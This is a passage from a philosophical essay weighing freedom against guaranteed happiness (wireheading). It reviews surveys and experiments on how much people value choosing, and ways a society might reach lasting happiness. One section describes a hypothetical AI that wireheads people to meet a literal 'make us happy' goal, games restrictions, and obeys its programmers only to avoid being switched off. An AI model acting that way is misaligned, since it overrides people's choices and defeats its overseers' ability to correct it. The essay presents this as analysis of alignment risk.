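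Contact with reality and freedom usually go together in these scenarios, but they don't have to. De Brigard's 2025 chapter discusses Second Life, an online virtual world in which users find meaning and fulfilment. Although the world is simulated, its users make real decisions about what to build and whom to talk to, and they can log off. A prisoner in West Virginia is in full contact with reality but has very little liberty. The 87 per cent who stayed in the machine to avoid prison were therefore not simply choosing happiness over freedom. Some of them may have stayed because they at least felt free in the life they knew.

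Weijers accidentally ran a small test of how much freedom matters when he reworded his Boris scenario. In the earlier version, which he gave to students in Wellington in 2011, people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 75 of 124 students (60 per cent) chose the machine for Boris. In the later version, people only felt as if they made autonomous decisions and didn't really do the things they experienced, and support fell to 55 per cent.

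If the students had cared strongly about autonomy, the drop might have been bigger. But a gap of five or six points could easily be chance in groups this small, and the two groups answered a year apart. Some students may also have missed the clause, which comes in the middle of a long description. And the new wording made the experiences less real as well as less free, so even a large drop wouldn't have shown that freedom was the reason.

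Rowland's survey has the same ambiguity because it reused the later wording. Ninety per cent of people recommended the real life to Boris, but that was also the only life in which he would make his own decisions, so some of them may have been favouring autonomy rather than reality.

### A survey that would separate them

A better survey would keep everyone in the real world and vary freedom and happiness independently. *'More than a feeling'*, a study of attitudes to animal welfare, used a similar design. Its 502 American respondents each read one of four descriptions of a chimpanzee. She felt either good or bad, and she led either a natural and healthy life or an unnatural and unhealthy one. With all four combinations, researchers can separately estimate how much each factor matters.

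A survey could test freedom in the same way by describing a stranger called Marta, who has a real job and real friends. In half of the descriptions she makes her own decisions. In the other half an agency picks her job, her home and her partner, and she knows this but can't opt out. Her average happiness is either 5 or 9 out of 10. Each respondent reads one description and rates how good Marta's life is for her. Since nobody compares two lives, nobody can choose the freer one just because it is no less happy, and people who think freedom is irrelevant will give the same ratings with or without it.

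The ratings would also give an exchange rate between happiness and autonomy. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra point of happiness raised the average rating by half a point, and that Marta making her own decisions raised it by one point. Respondents would then be treating her autonomy as worth two points of happiness. The real rate might change as she got happier, and the survey would need more than two levels of happiness to detect that.

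Many respondents won't believe that Marta's happiness could be a 9 when an agency runs her life. The survey should therefore ask them how happy they think she is, and the researchers should check whether people who accept the description still rate her life lower. Otherwise the researchers might mistake doubts about her happiness for a preference for freedom.

Two additions would bring the survey closer to wireheading. The first is a description in which an implant removes Marta's wish to make plans. An agency that runs her life has power over her, but a wirehead might have no master. Researchers could then see whether people object to the agency's power or to the loss of autonomy itself. The second addition is to vary the risk, since the two futures differ in that too. Some descriptions should guarantee Marta's happiness for life, and others should give her an even chance of ending up very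 happy or miserable.

Smith doubts that any survey about such machines can work, because respondents can't get into the state of mind of someone who really faces the decision. The Internet Encyclopedia replies that a detached person is likely to judge more rationally. That may be true when respondents judge which life is better, but it is less reassuring when the question is how much they value their freedom, because they can rate Marta's freedom highly without giving up anything to keep their own.

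## What freedom is worth to people in choice experiments and surveys

Some economists have offered people real money and measured how much of it they would give up to decide for themselves. In the most careful of these experiments, most people would pay a little to choose, but about a quarter would pay to have somebody else choose.

### Paying to choose between two equally good lotteries

People usually have a practical reason to make their own decisions. A woman who orders her own dinner gets the dish she likes, whereas a friend ordering for her would have to guess. If she pays to keep the choice, she may be paying to get the dish she likes. To find out what choosing is worth to her in itself, an experimenter needs a menu on which the woman likes every dish equally.

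In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) built such menus out of lotteries. Each participant first made ten choices between two lotteries. Lottery A gave a 25 per cent chance of 600 points and a 75 per cent chance of 1,600. Lottery B gave an even chance of 600 points or a larger prize, which varied between 1,890 and 2,840 points. Someone who prefers A when B's larger prize is 2,200 and B when it is 2,400 must like the two equally at some prize in between. A computer program chose each new prize to narrow down that point and to test whether the person was answering consistently.

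In the second step, participants saw lottery A beside the version of B that they seemed to like exactly as much. They could pick one themselves or leave the choice to an anonymous participant, whose fee was the same either way. Participants made this decision ten times. Choosing for themselves sometimes cost up to 600 points and sometimes earned a bonus of up to 600. One of the ten decisions, drawn at random, counted for real money.

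If either lottery is worth U to a person, choosing in itself is worth d, and the price of choosing is p, then choosing is worth U + d − p in total and delegating is worth U. The person should therefore choose whenever p is below d, and the price at which they switch to delegating measures d. For someone who cares only about results, d is zero, so they should delegate if choosing costs anything and choose if it earns a bonus.

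Freundt and colleagues ran the experiment online, repeated it with university students in a Swiss laboratory, and then ran a version in which a coin toss replaced the other participant.

| Who decides if you don't | Participants | Would pay to choose | Indifferent | Would pay not to choose | Average value of choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person (online) | 1,422 | 53.8% | 19.1% | 27.1% | 67 points |
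| Another person (laboratory) | 123 | 45.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% | 43 points |
| A coin (online) | 195 | 46.7% | 22.1% | 31.3% | 33 points |

In the main online experiment, participants valued choosing at an average of 67 points, or 5 per cent of lottery A's value. The median was only 12 points, because a minority who valued choosing highly pulled the average up. People who would pay to choose gave up 14 per cent of the lottery's value on average, and those who would pay to avoid choosing gave up 9 per cent. The sums were tiny, since ten points were worth less than a penny, but the students in the laboratory played for more money and gave similar answers.

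The method works only if participants liked the two lotteries equally. The 743 people who ended up choosing for themselves split almost evenly, with 49.3 per cent taking A and 50.7 per cent taking B. Among the half of the sample who had answered most consistently, the average value of choosing was slightly higher, at 5.6 per cent. Picking the better lottery would have gained these people less than 1 per cent, so hidden preferences between the lotteries can't explain the result. But the researchers had to leave out 370 people whose point of indifference they couldn't locate.

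This is better evidence that people value choosing for its own sake than any survey about an experience machine, because people who delegated gave up only one decision and kept their contact with reality and their families.

### Why it matters who decides instead

On average, participants valued choosing half as much when the alternative was a coin flip as when it was another person deciding. Among the 97 most consistent participants in the coin version, the average value was only 15 points, too little to distinguish from zero. If people mainly wanted to make the decision themselves, losing it to a coin should bother them about as much as losing it to a person.

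People therefore seem to pay partly to keep anyone else from deciding for them, which is closer to freedom from interference or domination than to autonomy. A wirehead who controls her own switch gives up running her life, but she doesn't give anyone else control of it. The only part of the value that clearly applies to her is what people still pay to decide for themselves when the alternative is a coin toss rather than another person's choice.

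However, the coin may make autonomy look less valuable than it is. Some participants may have felt that tossing a coin was their own way of deciding, in which case they gave up no autonomy. Participants also knew the odds with the coin but not with the person.

Attitudes to chance could also explain both results. Some people like to leave a close decision to chance and others dislike it, and letting an anonymous stranger decide is a bit like flipping a coin. The people who paid to choose may have been avoiding randomness rather than protecting their freedom. Freundt and colleagues accept that their experiment can't rule this out, though a dislike of randomness wouldn't explain why people pay more to keep a decision from a person than from a coin.

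### When choosing is a chore

Grüner and Rohde (2022), in *The Value of Choice*, found less enthusiasm for choosing. Their 3,984 participants came from a random sample of the German population. Most picked one of three coin tosses. The first paid 9 or 11 euros, the second 7 or 14, and the third 5 or 17. The researchers later paid 750 participants, drawn by lot.

Some people saw all the coin tosses together. Others saw one set apart, and could either take it or go on to a second screen and choose among the rest. They knew from the start what every coin toss was. When the coin toss was set apart, 38 per cent took it, compared with 24 per cent when it appeared alongside the others. The layout should have made no difference if people cared only about which coin toss they ended up with.

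Grüner and Rohde infer that the average person would give up a little money to avoid a further choice. They estimate that about 41 per cent of people put a positive value on making one. The estimated values range from minus 11 per cent to plus 8 per cent of the payout.

Hurrying to finish doesn't seem to explain the gap. A typical participant spent 12 seconds on the second screen, but the gap hardly changed (23 per cent against 36) when the researchers left out the quickest participants.

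Careless clicking is a more serious worry. Someone who clicks at random takes the first of three options a third of the time, but takes an option that stands apart half the time, because the first screen then has only two buttons. This would produce a gap even if nobody cared about choosing. But about 84 per cent of participants would have had to click at random to produce the whole gap, and too many picked the safest coin toss for that to be true. Carelessness therefore probably explains only part of the result.

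The larger problem is that people who took the preselected option didn't give up much freedom. All the coin tosses remained available, and nobody else made the decision. Grüner and Rohde regard the preselection as outside interference, but it is very mild, like a shop recommending a wine. A customer who buys the recommended bottle saves herself some effort and could have chosen another.

Grüner and Rohde also describe an experiment by the economists Fabrice Le Lec and Benoît Tarroux, in which people valued a set of options less than the best option in it. Le Lec and Tarroux warned that people who don't want more options may still object to somebody else interfering with the ones they have.

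This helps reconcile the German results with those of Freundt and colleagues. People paid most to choose when another person would otherwise decide, and less when a coin would. On average, they preferred not to choose when the alternative was a ready-made option they could refuse. The comparison is rough because the samples and methods differ, but it suggests that many people find deciding tiresome and still don't want to be overruled.

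### Giving up control for economic security

The experiments above involved decisions that nobody could get badly wrong. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2022) studied what happens when people keep failing. In it, 77 American students drew cards worth $1 to $9 from four decks. Their pay depended on their average, and they knew that most people averaged $5, so anything lower felt like a loss.

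In the easy version, one deck paid best. In the hard version, students had to draw from the decks in a particular nine-step sequence, which none of them worked out. Two automated managers took turns supervising. One told the students to decide for themselves, while the other gave orders ("When I'm in charge, decisions must be made through me") and made students repeat a turn until they obeyed.

Following orders earned students about $5.71 in both versions. When they chose for themselves, they averaged $6.13 in the easy version and $3.84 in the hard one. Asked which manager they would prefer if they did the task again, 84 per cent chose the one who let them choose after the easy version, compared with only 43 per cent after the hard version. Students also felt more secure under the manager who gave orders in the hard version, which explained part of the change in preference in the statistical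 analysis.

The 84 per cent is weak evidence of how much students valued freedom, because in the easy version choosing also paid better. The 43 per cent is better evidence, because these students wanted to keep control even though it had cost them $1.87, about a third of what the manager would have earned for them. But some may have hoped to work out the sequence next time, and others may have disliked being ordered about. The question was also hypothetical, since nobody did the task again.

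An earlier experiment in the same paper varied how much pay students had to give up for freedom. In a series of imaginary job offers, the manager who allowed choice always paid less. When the difference was $1, 64 per cent took the job with choice. When that job paid $1 and the other paid $9, 93 per cent took the $9 job.

Dostoevsky's Inquisitor said that people would trade their freedom for bread. Many of the students made a smaller version of that trade for money, though they weren't hungry. This doesn't show that people don't want freedom, because a student who obeys orders for an extra $8 may still value her freedom at $5.

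The results fit Silverstein's theory slightly better, since it implies that people whose choices go badly should come to care less about choosing. Students rated their satisfaction with each card on an 11-point scale. When the card was a gain, they were a little happier with it if they had chosen the deck (8.47 against 8.18). When it was a loss, choosing made no detectable difference. This suggests that people enjoy choosing less when it goes badly. However, the students may have wanted freedom as much as ever in the hard version but thought they had to give up too much for it. An hour of card games also can't show whether years of bad luck would make people want freedom less.

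### What people would trade happiness for

To compare happiness with other goods, researchers ask people to choose between imaginary lives, or between small changes to their own, because happiness, unlike money, can't be handed out in a laboratory.

Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017) asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between a happier life and one that was better in health, income, family, career success or education. Most people chose the happier life, though a considerable number would rather be healthy than happy. Freedom was not one of the alternatives, so the survey can show that people will give up happiness for something else, but not that they will do so for freedom.

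In *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues described pairs of options and asked people which they would choose and which would give them greater well-being. The two answers usually agreed, but people sometimes chose the option they expected to make them less happy. How much control they expected to have over their lives helped explain their choices, even after accounting for expected happiness. So did their sense of purpose, their family's happiness and their social status.

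If people wanted control only because it would make them happier, control should have had no influence once the researchers accounted for happiness. The result therefore supports the claim that people value directing their own lives for its own sake. It is weaker evidence than the lottery experiment, because a single rating measures expected happiness only roughly. A woman might give two jobs the same happiness rating but still lean towards the one with more control because she thinks it would be very slightly more pleasant.

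*Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014), a later survey of about 4,600 Americans, compared many aspects of life. Respondents valued freedom highly, but also happiness, life satisfaction, family, health, security and moral values.

*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of this kind. The researchers asked people to rate their own lives from 0 to 100 on 126 aspects and then to choose between small changes in those ratings. Someone who prefers two extra points of health to six extra points of social status, for example, must value a point of health more than three times as much as a point of status. The researchers used more than half a million such choices by 896 people to estimate how much people value one extra point of each aspect.

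"Your children's health" came first, at 67 times the value of the average aspect. The standard measures of happiness and life satisfaction scored only 1.6 to 2 times the average. This may partly be because people gave answers that sounded respectable. But the researchers also asked which wishes people would be embarrassed to admit, and embarrassment accounted for only about 15 per cent of the variation between aspects.

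People would apparently give up a lot of their own happiness for other things, but mostly not for freedom. According to the researchers' slides, all of the ten most valued aspects concern family or other loved ones, and several concern how happy or healthy those people are. "Your children being able to live happy lives" came fifth. Guaranteed contentment would keep everyone's children healthy and happy, so a parent could accept it for their children's sake, and the finding doesn't clearly count against wireheading.

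According to the study's revised summary, people most value family, health, and financial freedom and security. This kind of freedom means having enough money to do what one wants without worrying about bills. Wireheading would remove the worry, but it would also leave people with nothing they wanted to do.

### Hospitals nobody would pick

In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked whether people value options that nobody needs. They surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries, including Brazil, China, Japan, Turkey and the United States. Participants read about two identical men, Mr Green and Mr Yellow, who each needed minor surgery and four days in hospital to recover. Each man's insurance plan offered a different set of hospitals, each with separate scores for staff and comfort.

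Participants compared 15 pairs of plans. For each pair, they said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which plan was better all things considered. When participants thought that one plan offered more freedom but no better hospital, they still called it the better plan in 48 per cent of cases, apparently because they valued the freedom for itself. More than 80 per cent of participants did this at least once. The pattern was very similar in all ten countries.

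The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants had many chances to be counted in it and one careless answer was enough. The answers to individual comparisons, reported in the study's 2023 working paper version, are more useful. The table gives four of them.

| Comparison | Plan with more hospitals is better | Plan with fewer is better | Equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
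| Same two hospitals, with or without a slightly worse third | 41% | 15% | 45% |
| Same two hospitals, with or without a terrible third | 25% | 28% | 48% |
| Three good hospitals, or one that is slightly better | 29% | 52% | 20% |
| Three mediocre hospitals, or one that is much better | 16% | 73% | 12% |

In the first comparison, the third hospital scored lower than the others on both staff and comfort, so a patient had no obvious reason to pick it. Two in five people still thought it improved the plan. Some may have wanted a fallback in case the better hospitals were full, although Ferreira and colleagues report that a wish for flexibility doesn't account for their main results. When the extra hospital was terrible, people were about as likely to think it made the plan worse as better.

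The last two comparisons are closer to the choice between the two futures, because participants had to trade freedom against quality. 29 per cent of participants preferred the plan with more choice when the single hospital was only slightly better, and 16 per cent did when it was much better. Many people who would otherwise favour freedom therefore give it up for a large enough gain in quality.

The participants were choosing for someone else, so freedom was easy to recommend because they gave up nothing themselves. They also mostly judged freedom by the number of hospitals available, but having more options is different from running one's own life. A person can run her own life with only one hospital in reach, and a wirehead would never think about her hospitals even if her insurance covered a hundred of them.

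### Feeling free and being satisfied with life

The World Values Survey, which interviews people in dozens of countries, asks respondents how satisfied they are with their lives and how much free choice and control they feel they have over the way their lives turn out. The economist Paolo Verme (2009) combined its data with data from its European counterpart and found that respondents' answers about freedom and control predicted their life satisfaction better than health, employment, income, marriage or religion did.

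This is a correlation between two feelings, so either could cause the other. Being pleased with life may make people feel in charge of it, and cheerful people may rate everything highly. Even if feeling free does make people more satisfied, that would only show that freedom is useful, which hedonists already accept, and not that people value it for its own sake.

People who feel freer are also not noticeably more willing to pay for choices. Freundt and colleagues asked 791 of their participants the World Values Survey question. Those who felt one standard deviation freer valued choosing by only about 0.06 of a standard deviation more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. How much freedom people feel they have is different from how much they want.

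Payne and Schimmack (2026) find that autonomy predicts life satisfaction even after accounting for people's pleasant and unpleasant feelings. People seem to count autonomy itself when they judge how their lives are going. If it mattered to them only because it made them feel good, it would not improve the prediction once their feelings were known.

If so, a current that supplied only pleasant feelings might leave that judgement unchanged. But such leftover correlations are hard to interpret. If questionnaires measure feelings imperfectly, autonomy may predict satisfaction partly because it correlates with feelings that the questionnaires missed. A hedonist can also accept that people judge their lives partly by their autonomy, but argue that they are mistaken to do so.

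### From one decision to a whole life

For several reasons, we can't conclude from the 5 per cent figure in the lottery experiment that people would give up their freedom for any life more than 5 per cent happier.

People who took part in these experiments already had plenty of freedom in their daily lives, so one more decision may have been worth very little to them. That doesn't show they could easily do without freedom, just as the low price of a glass of water doesn't show that people could do without water. Freundt and colleagues similarly suggest that the value of an extra choice may depend on how much autonomy a person has in everyday life.

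The survey of 126 aspects of life, in which every change was between one and eight points out of 100, has the same problem. Benjamin and colleagues found that, for many aspects, the people with the lowest levels valued an extra point most. If freedom works like that, the first few points a person loses will matter much less than the last few.

Permanence also matters. A participant who let a stranger pick her lottery had decided to do so, and she could make her own decision a minute later. Many people happily let a friend order for them in a restaurant, but few would sign a contract never to order again. So the 27 per cent who paid to avoid choosing wanted to be rid of one decision, and were not volunteering to give up their ability to make decisions in return for guaranteed contentment.

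These considerations suggest that the experiments underestimate what people would want in return for giving up all their freedom, but others suggest that they overestimate it. Choosing between two equally good lotteries is pleasant enough, because neither choice can be a mistake. But people can agonise over choosing a career or deciding whether to stop a dying parent's treatment, and they might pay a lot to be spared some of those decisions. The students who kept losing at cards became much more willing to take orders.

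A person's willingness to pay may also depend on being made an offer. Freundt and colleagues note that people who would pay to keep a decision might be better off if someone had chosen for them without ever raising the question. People born into guaranteed contentment would never face the question, but most people now alive would have to be asked or have wireheading forced on them.

The main limitation of these experiments is that nobody stood to gain very much. The largest prizes were a few euros or dollars, or a more comfortable hospital stay for an imaginary man. Even so, support for freedom fell steeply as the reward for giving it up increased. Guaranteed contentment would be worth far more than $9, but people would have to give up far more than control over a deck of cards to get it. Small experiments can't show how people would weigh that trade, because nobody knows whether the gain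 or the loss would grow faster in their judgment.

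## How a society could reach lasting happiness, and how much freedom each route leaves

Nobody is in a position to offer everyone guaranteed contentment at once, as the thought experiment imagines. A real society could reach it gradually, as one person after another chose to stimulate their own brain, or a powerful AI system could impose it. People could also raise their hedonic set points and otherwise keep running their own lives. If that worked, it would bring lasting happiness but would not guarantee contentment.

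### People who choose the wire one by one

In *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) argue that wireheading could spread like an addictive drug. People enjoy food less as they get full, but direct brain stimulation has no such limit. People who could always get more pleasure might stop working, having children and looking after their health.

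Technology keeps making reward stimulation cheaper and easier to copy. In 2015 researchers made a yeast that produces the opioid hydrocodone, and police can't intercept a drug that people brew at home. Electrodes are harder to get because implanting them takes expensive surgery with about a 3 per cent risk of bleeding in the brain. Few healthy people would have this done for pleasure. But if millions of people already had brain implants for other purposes, wireheading might require only a change of settings, and people could share the instructions online.

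Turchin and Denkenberger think the most dangerous technology would seem harmless at first. It would be easy to use, tempt people to take higher doses and make them want to share it. It would also harm people slowly enough to become popular before anyone noticed the damage, but too fast for society to adapt. Heroin doesn't meet these conditions because nearly everyone knows its effects.

This is a demanding list, and their forecast is fairly cautious. In 2018 they thought brain-stimulating technologies could multiply rapidly within 10 to 30 years. They considered it "very unlikely" that reward stimulation alone would cause human extinction, but thought it could contribute to the collapse of a civilisation with other problems.

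Much of their evidence comes from drug studies. In one experiment they cite, monkeys could inject themselves with stimulants almost without limit. Most of those on cocaine or amphetamines died within five days, but three of the five on another stimulant, diethylpropion, survived the whole month. So nearly unlimited access is not always fatal, even for monkeys. Some of the monkeys that died had overdosed, which an electric current might not cause.

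Natural selection should work against wireheading as well, since people who lose interest in sex and children leave few descendants. The philosopher David Pearce often makes the same argument about people who refuse on principle to have children. *Wireheading Done Right*, by Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute, extends it to wireheads stuck in a single kind of bliss.

Turchin and Denkenberger agree that selection would probably eliminate wireheading eventually, but they doubt there would be enough time. Suppose 90 per cent of people became wireheads and had no children. If the remaining tenth grew by a quarter each generation, they would need about ten generations, or 250 years, to restore the population. Selection would also have little effect if machines raised the children. In guaranteed contentment, machines do all the work, so wireheads could have descendants without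 wanting any.

### Why people might refuse, and when they would stop refusing

Tomasik (2014), an essay on how animals and machines can fake their own rewards, gives another reason to expect few wireheads. People can judge an action by their current goals or by how satisfied they will be afterwards. Anyone who judges by current goals will usually refuse wireheading, because a wirehead stops pursuing those goals.

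Tomasik illustrates such goals with a formula. A parent of two might care about

own happiness + 0.5 × first child's happiness + 0.5 × second child's happiness.

Suppose a mother's happiness is 5 out of 10 and her only child's is 8, for a total of 13. Wireheading would raise hers to 10, but if she then neglected her child and the child's happiness fell to 2, the total would be 12. She should refuse the wire, although she would have no regrets once the current was on.

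If the children got the wire too, all three would be at 10 and the total would rise to 20. So a mother with these goals would refuse the wire for herself alone but accept guaranteed contentment for the whole family. People in Weijers's survey were also more willing to enter an experience machine if their families had already done so. To keep refusing, the mother would have to value something besides happiness. Tomasik thinks people also care about things like knowledge and justice, and autonomy could be another.

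Tomasik says he is unsure how common wireheading would be. People don't consistently act on their considered goals, and many smokers who want to quit keep smoking. A friend of his observed that society is already moving somewhat towards wireheading through junk food, films and video games. A woman who would refuse a permanent implant might accept an hour of stimulation after work. Each step could seem harmless given her current goals, but also change the goals she uses to judge the next step.

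If wireheading spread this way, nobody would have to interfere with anyone. Heavy users would lose their autonomy, while people who abstained would keep theirs but might have to live in a collapsing society. Preventing this would involve some interference. Turchin and Denkenberger favour mild stimulation that people give themselves under the control of "some paternalistic entity". They also suggest altering the brain to make unlimited wireheading impossible.

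Both measures could protect autonomy, but they would also give someone power over other people's moods. A cap on the current would be less worrying if voters could change it than if an unaccountable authority set it.

### An AI system that takes "happiness" literally

An AI system told to make people happy might wirehead them even if they had never asked for it. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explain the danger with a story about a genie that has almost unlimited power. You have fifty years to write a consistent set of moral principles, which the genie will then follow exactly and enforce throughout the universe forever. Muehlhauser and Helm think an AI that kept improving itself could behave in much the same way.

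If programmers told an AI to maximise human pleasure, defined as the "pleasure gloss" that hedonic hotspots in the brain add to sensations, the AI could add this gloss to everything people felt. It could also rebuild their brains to take the greatest possible pleasure in one easily supplied experience, such as lying still on the ground.

Telling the AI to satisfy people's desires would not solve the problem. Two people may want the same house, and one person may want incompatible things. The AI could avoid both conflicts and satisfy every desire by rewiring everyone to want only to lie on the ground.

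Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it in terms of mathematical operations. According to IEET, a technology think tank, Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal "make us happy" that puts electrodes in people's pleasure centres and keeps them in a permanent "bliss loop".

Adding restrictions to an AI's goal may not help. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has to make people smile, so it paralyses their faces in a grin. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles.

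Muehlhauser and Helm say that our dislike of worlds like the bliss loop suggests we value more than pleasure. This is Nozick's argument again, so the replies from Ord and Silverstein apply to it too. Even hedonists have reason to be afraid, though. If the programmers defined pleasure as activity in the dopamine system, the AI might give people intense wanting and no liking, and it might be too powerful for anyone to correct the mistake.

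Muehlhauser and Helm give no probability for any of this and admit that they can't predict exactly what such an AI would do. A badly worded instruction could go wrong in many ways besides producing human wireheads. For example, the AI might keep no humans and instead fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds that replay one pleasant experience.

### Would a clever machine make such a stupid mistake?

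Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, calls these scenarios incoherent. He argues that an AI clever enough to overpower humanity would know that its own reasoning could go wrong. If its programmers protested that they never wanted a dopamine drip, it should take the protest as evidence of an error, but the scenarios require it not to care.

Bostrom thinks the AI might reply that way. In a passage that IEET quotes, he says that the AI may understand what its programmers meant. But its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant, so it has no reason to obey them except to stop them from switching it off. A tax lawyer who finds a loophole also knows what the legislators intended. Loosemore's argument is good if the danger is an AI that misunderstands its instructions, but much weaker if the AI understands them and has the wrong goal.

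Loosemore is more convincing when he says that the danger depends on how the AI is designed. He expects trouble from systems that reason from explicit statements of their goals, and has more faith in systems that weigh many loose constraints at once, as brains do. The leading AI models of 2026 are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text, so they are closer to the second design, and nobody has to define happiness for them in code. They can easily explain why most people would not want to live on a dopamine drip.

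However, training can also produce the wrong goal. Loosemore quotes an example of Yudkowsky's in which a neural network learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces. A very powerful AI built around that network might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Similarly, if an AI learned to maximise people's ratings of their own happiness, wireheads who always answered "10" would fully satisfy its goal.

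Some developers now publish principles that would weigh against imposing happiness on people. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, lists human agency among five values for its models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Earlier that year, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity was the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own, partly because it values human autonomy.

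These statements describe what the company wants. Its current models don't yet fully live up to the new version, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). An AI that respected people's choices also wouldn't necessarily prevent wireheading. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that people with a capable AI might keep asking it for more and more pleasant experiences. The AI would then be helping them wirehead themselves.

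If an AI put everyone in a bliss loop, people would lose every kind of freedom. They would not have chosen the stimulation, could not switch it off and would depend entirely on a system that nobody could hold accountable.

As a remedy, Muehlhauser and Helm suggest building an AI around the values people would have if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had. Such an AI would presumably protect autonomy if people still valued it after careful thought. But Muehlhauser and Helm leave open whose values should count and how far different people's values would converge. If the AI secretly arranged people's lives to fit these values, Yudkowsky's objection to a hidden puppet master would apply.

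### Raising the set point and keeping the ups and downs

Pearce and Gómez-Emilsson want people to be happy all the time without having the same feeling all the time. *Wireheading Done Right* describes a statistical model of mood that makes the idea easier to understand. In a simplified form,

change in mood = k × (set point − mood) + effect of events,

where k is the speed at which the mood returns. Suppose a man has a set point of 5 out of 10 and k is one half per week. A promotion lifts his mood to 9, but if nothing else happens it will be 7 a week later and 6 the week after. If his set point were 8, a painful loss might lower his mood to 4, and it would recover to 6 and then 7. The loss would still hurt, but he would return to a much better mood.

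In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce proposes raising the set point by editing genes. He expects future "biohackers" to use AI to find and correct the relevant ones, starting with single genes and eventually changing hundreds. They could then "recalibrate the hedonic treadmill" so that people enjoyed "gradients of lifelong bliss". People would feel less wonderful on bad days than on good ones, but would still feel well. This would answer the German neurologist Synofzik's objection that people need room for their moods to rise and fall.

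Gómez-Emilsson distinguishes three kinds of euphoria. "Fast" euphoria includes the excitement of taking a stimulant or looking forward to something, "slow" euphoria includes the feeling of opioids or a hug, and "spiritual" euphoria comes from how people see the big picture. Drugs that produce fast or slow euphoria lose their effect with repeated use and leave people anxious or depressed afterwards. Electrodes apparently avoid both problems, but users may press the button and neglect everything else.

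His solution is to rewire the brain so that experiencing one kind of euphoria makes it temporarily harder to sustain and makes another kind easier to reach. He imagines a couple, Link and Leona, who work energetically in the morning, explore strange and creative states in the afternoon and relax blissfully at night. They never feel bad, but they don't get stuck in one pleasure, because each gives way to the next.

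The design is ingenious, but nobody knows how to build it. Gómez-Emilsson's evidence is about ordinary moods. For his master's thesis, he analysed how hundreds of thousands of users of a social network moved between 176 emotions. Users who felt "blessed" or "loved", for example, tended to stay in positive emotions unusually long. This suggests that people return to their set point more slowly from some good moods than from others, but it doesn't show that anyone could engineer a daily cycle of bliss. *Wireheading Done Right* predicts that the research will cost billions of dollars and describes a future in which hundreds of thousands of people experiment on themselves over the coming centuries.

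### Would happier people still run their own lives?

If a higher set point worked as Pearce hopes, most of the conflict between freedom and happiness would disappear. People would still direct their own lives and make mistakes, but those mistakes would reduce their happiness less. This is a version of uncertain freedom with much better odds of happiness, and someone who values both has good reason to prefer it to wireheading.

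It depends, however, on whether very happy people would still act on bad news. A woman in a bad marriage might leave because her mood is at 2. With a higher set point she might be at 7 and stay. Pearce could answer that she would still leave if she expected to be at 9 without her husband, because differences in mood can motivate people as well as misery can.

Research on the brain offers some support for this answer. Muehlhauser and Helm cite studies suggesting that the brain usually represents the value of things relative to a changing reference point. But if feelings worked the same way, people might get used to the higher range, and a 7 might come to feel like a 2. Pearce therefore needs motivation to depend on differences and happiness to depend on levels. This may be possible, since wanting and liking can occur without each other. Some people are also naturally cheerful nearly all the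 time and still pursue their plans, which is probably the best evidence that a high set point is compatible with an active life.

The kind of happiness also matters. *Wireheading Done Right* warns that fast euphoria strengthens the urge to do whatever a person is doing at the time, and makes only the present seem to matter. Someone in an ordinary mood can save for a retirement decades away, while someone high on methamphetamine can hardly think beyond the next few hours. Slow euphoria seems less dangerous, although too much makes people unproductive.

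Turchin and Denkenberger similarly want artificial happiness to be "good enough but not too good". They think a person in a good working mood finds every task easy, but a person who feels too good can only stare at things. If so, happiness and autonomy could increase together up to a point, as they seem to in depressed patients who regain the energy to act. Beyond that point, more happiness would mean less autonomy, and people would face the original dilemma again, because a hedonist would still want more happiness but someone who valued autonomy would want to stop.

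### Who sets the baseline

At present nobody chooses their happiness set point, which depends partly on genes. An adult who could adjust her own would gain a new kind of control.

She would lose control if somebody else set it. An employer could raise its staff's mood instead of improving bad working conditions, and a government could do the same with its citizens. Gómez-Emilsson wants future people to be protected against mind control and able to leave any state of mind they get stuck in. These are sensible requirements, but he doesn't explain who would enforce them.

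Refusing might also make it harder to earn a living. Gómez-Emilsson thinks happy people will have to stay economically competitive or lose out to "pure replicators," beings that put everything into surviving and reproducing and don't care whether anyone feels good. The same competition would put pressure on people who declined the treatment. If happier workers were also more energetic, a man who preferred his natural moods might struggle to find a job, leaving him free to refuse only in the sense that nobody forced him to accept.

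Some methods would be easier to reverse than others. A patient can have an implant turned down, and her doctors can ask what she wants while it is off. Edits to hundreds of genes would be much harder to undo, and if parents made them before a child was born, the child would have no earlier mood for comparison. Children don't choose their genes now either, and many might be grateful for a cheerful temperament, but they could not turn it off temporarily to check whether they really approved of their parents' decision.

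## Whether a person can freely choose to give up freedom

A person who freely gives something up still loses it, as a man who gives his savings to charity has done what he wanted and is still poorer. If a woman understood a wireheading implant and asked for it, a defender can say that she lost only what she chose to lose. That may mean nobody wronged her, but it doesn't mean she lost nothing. Her consent matters more to whether anyone may stop her and whether her contentment afterwards is evidence that she chose well.

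### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought the state should leave adults alone in matters that concern only themselves. But in *On Liberty* (1859), he defended the law's refusal to recognise contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery.

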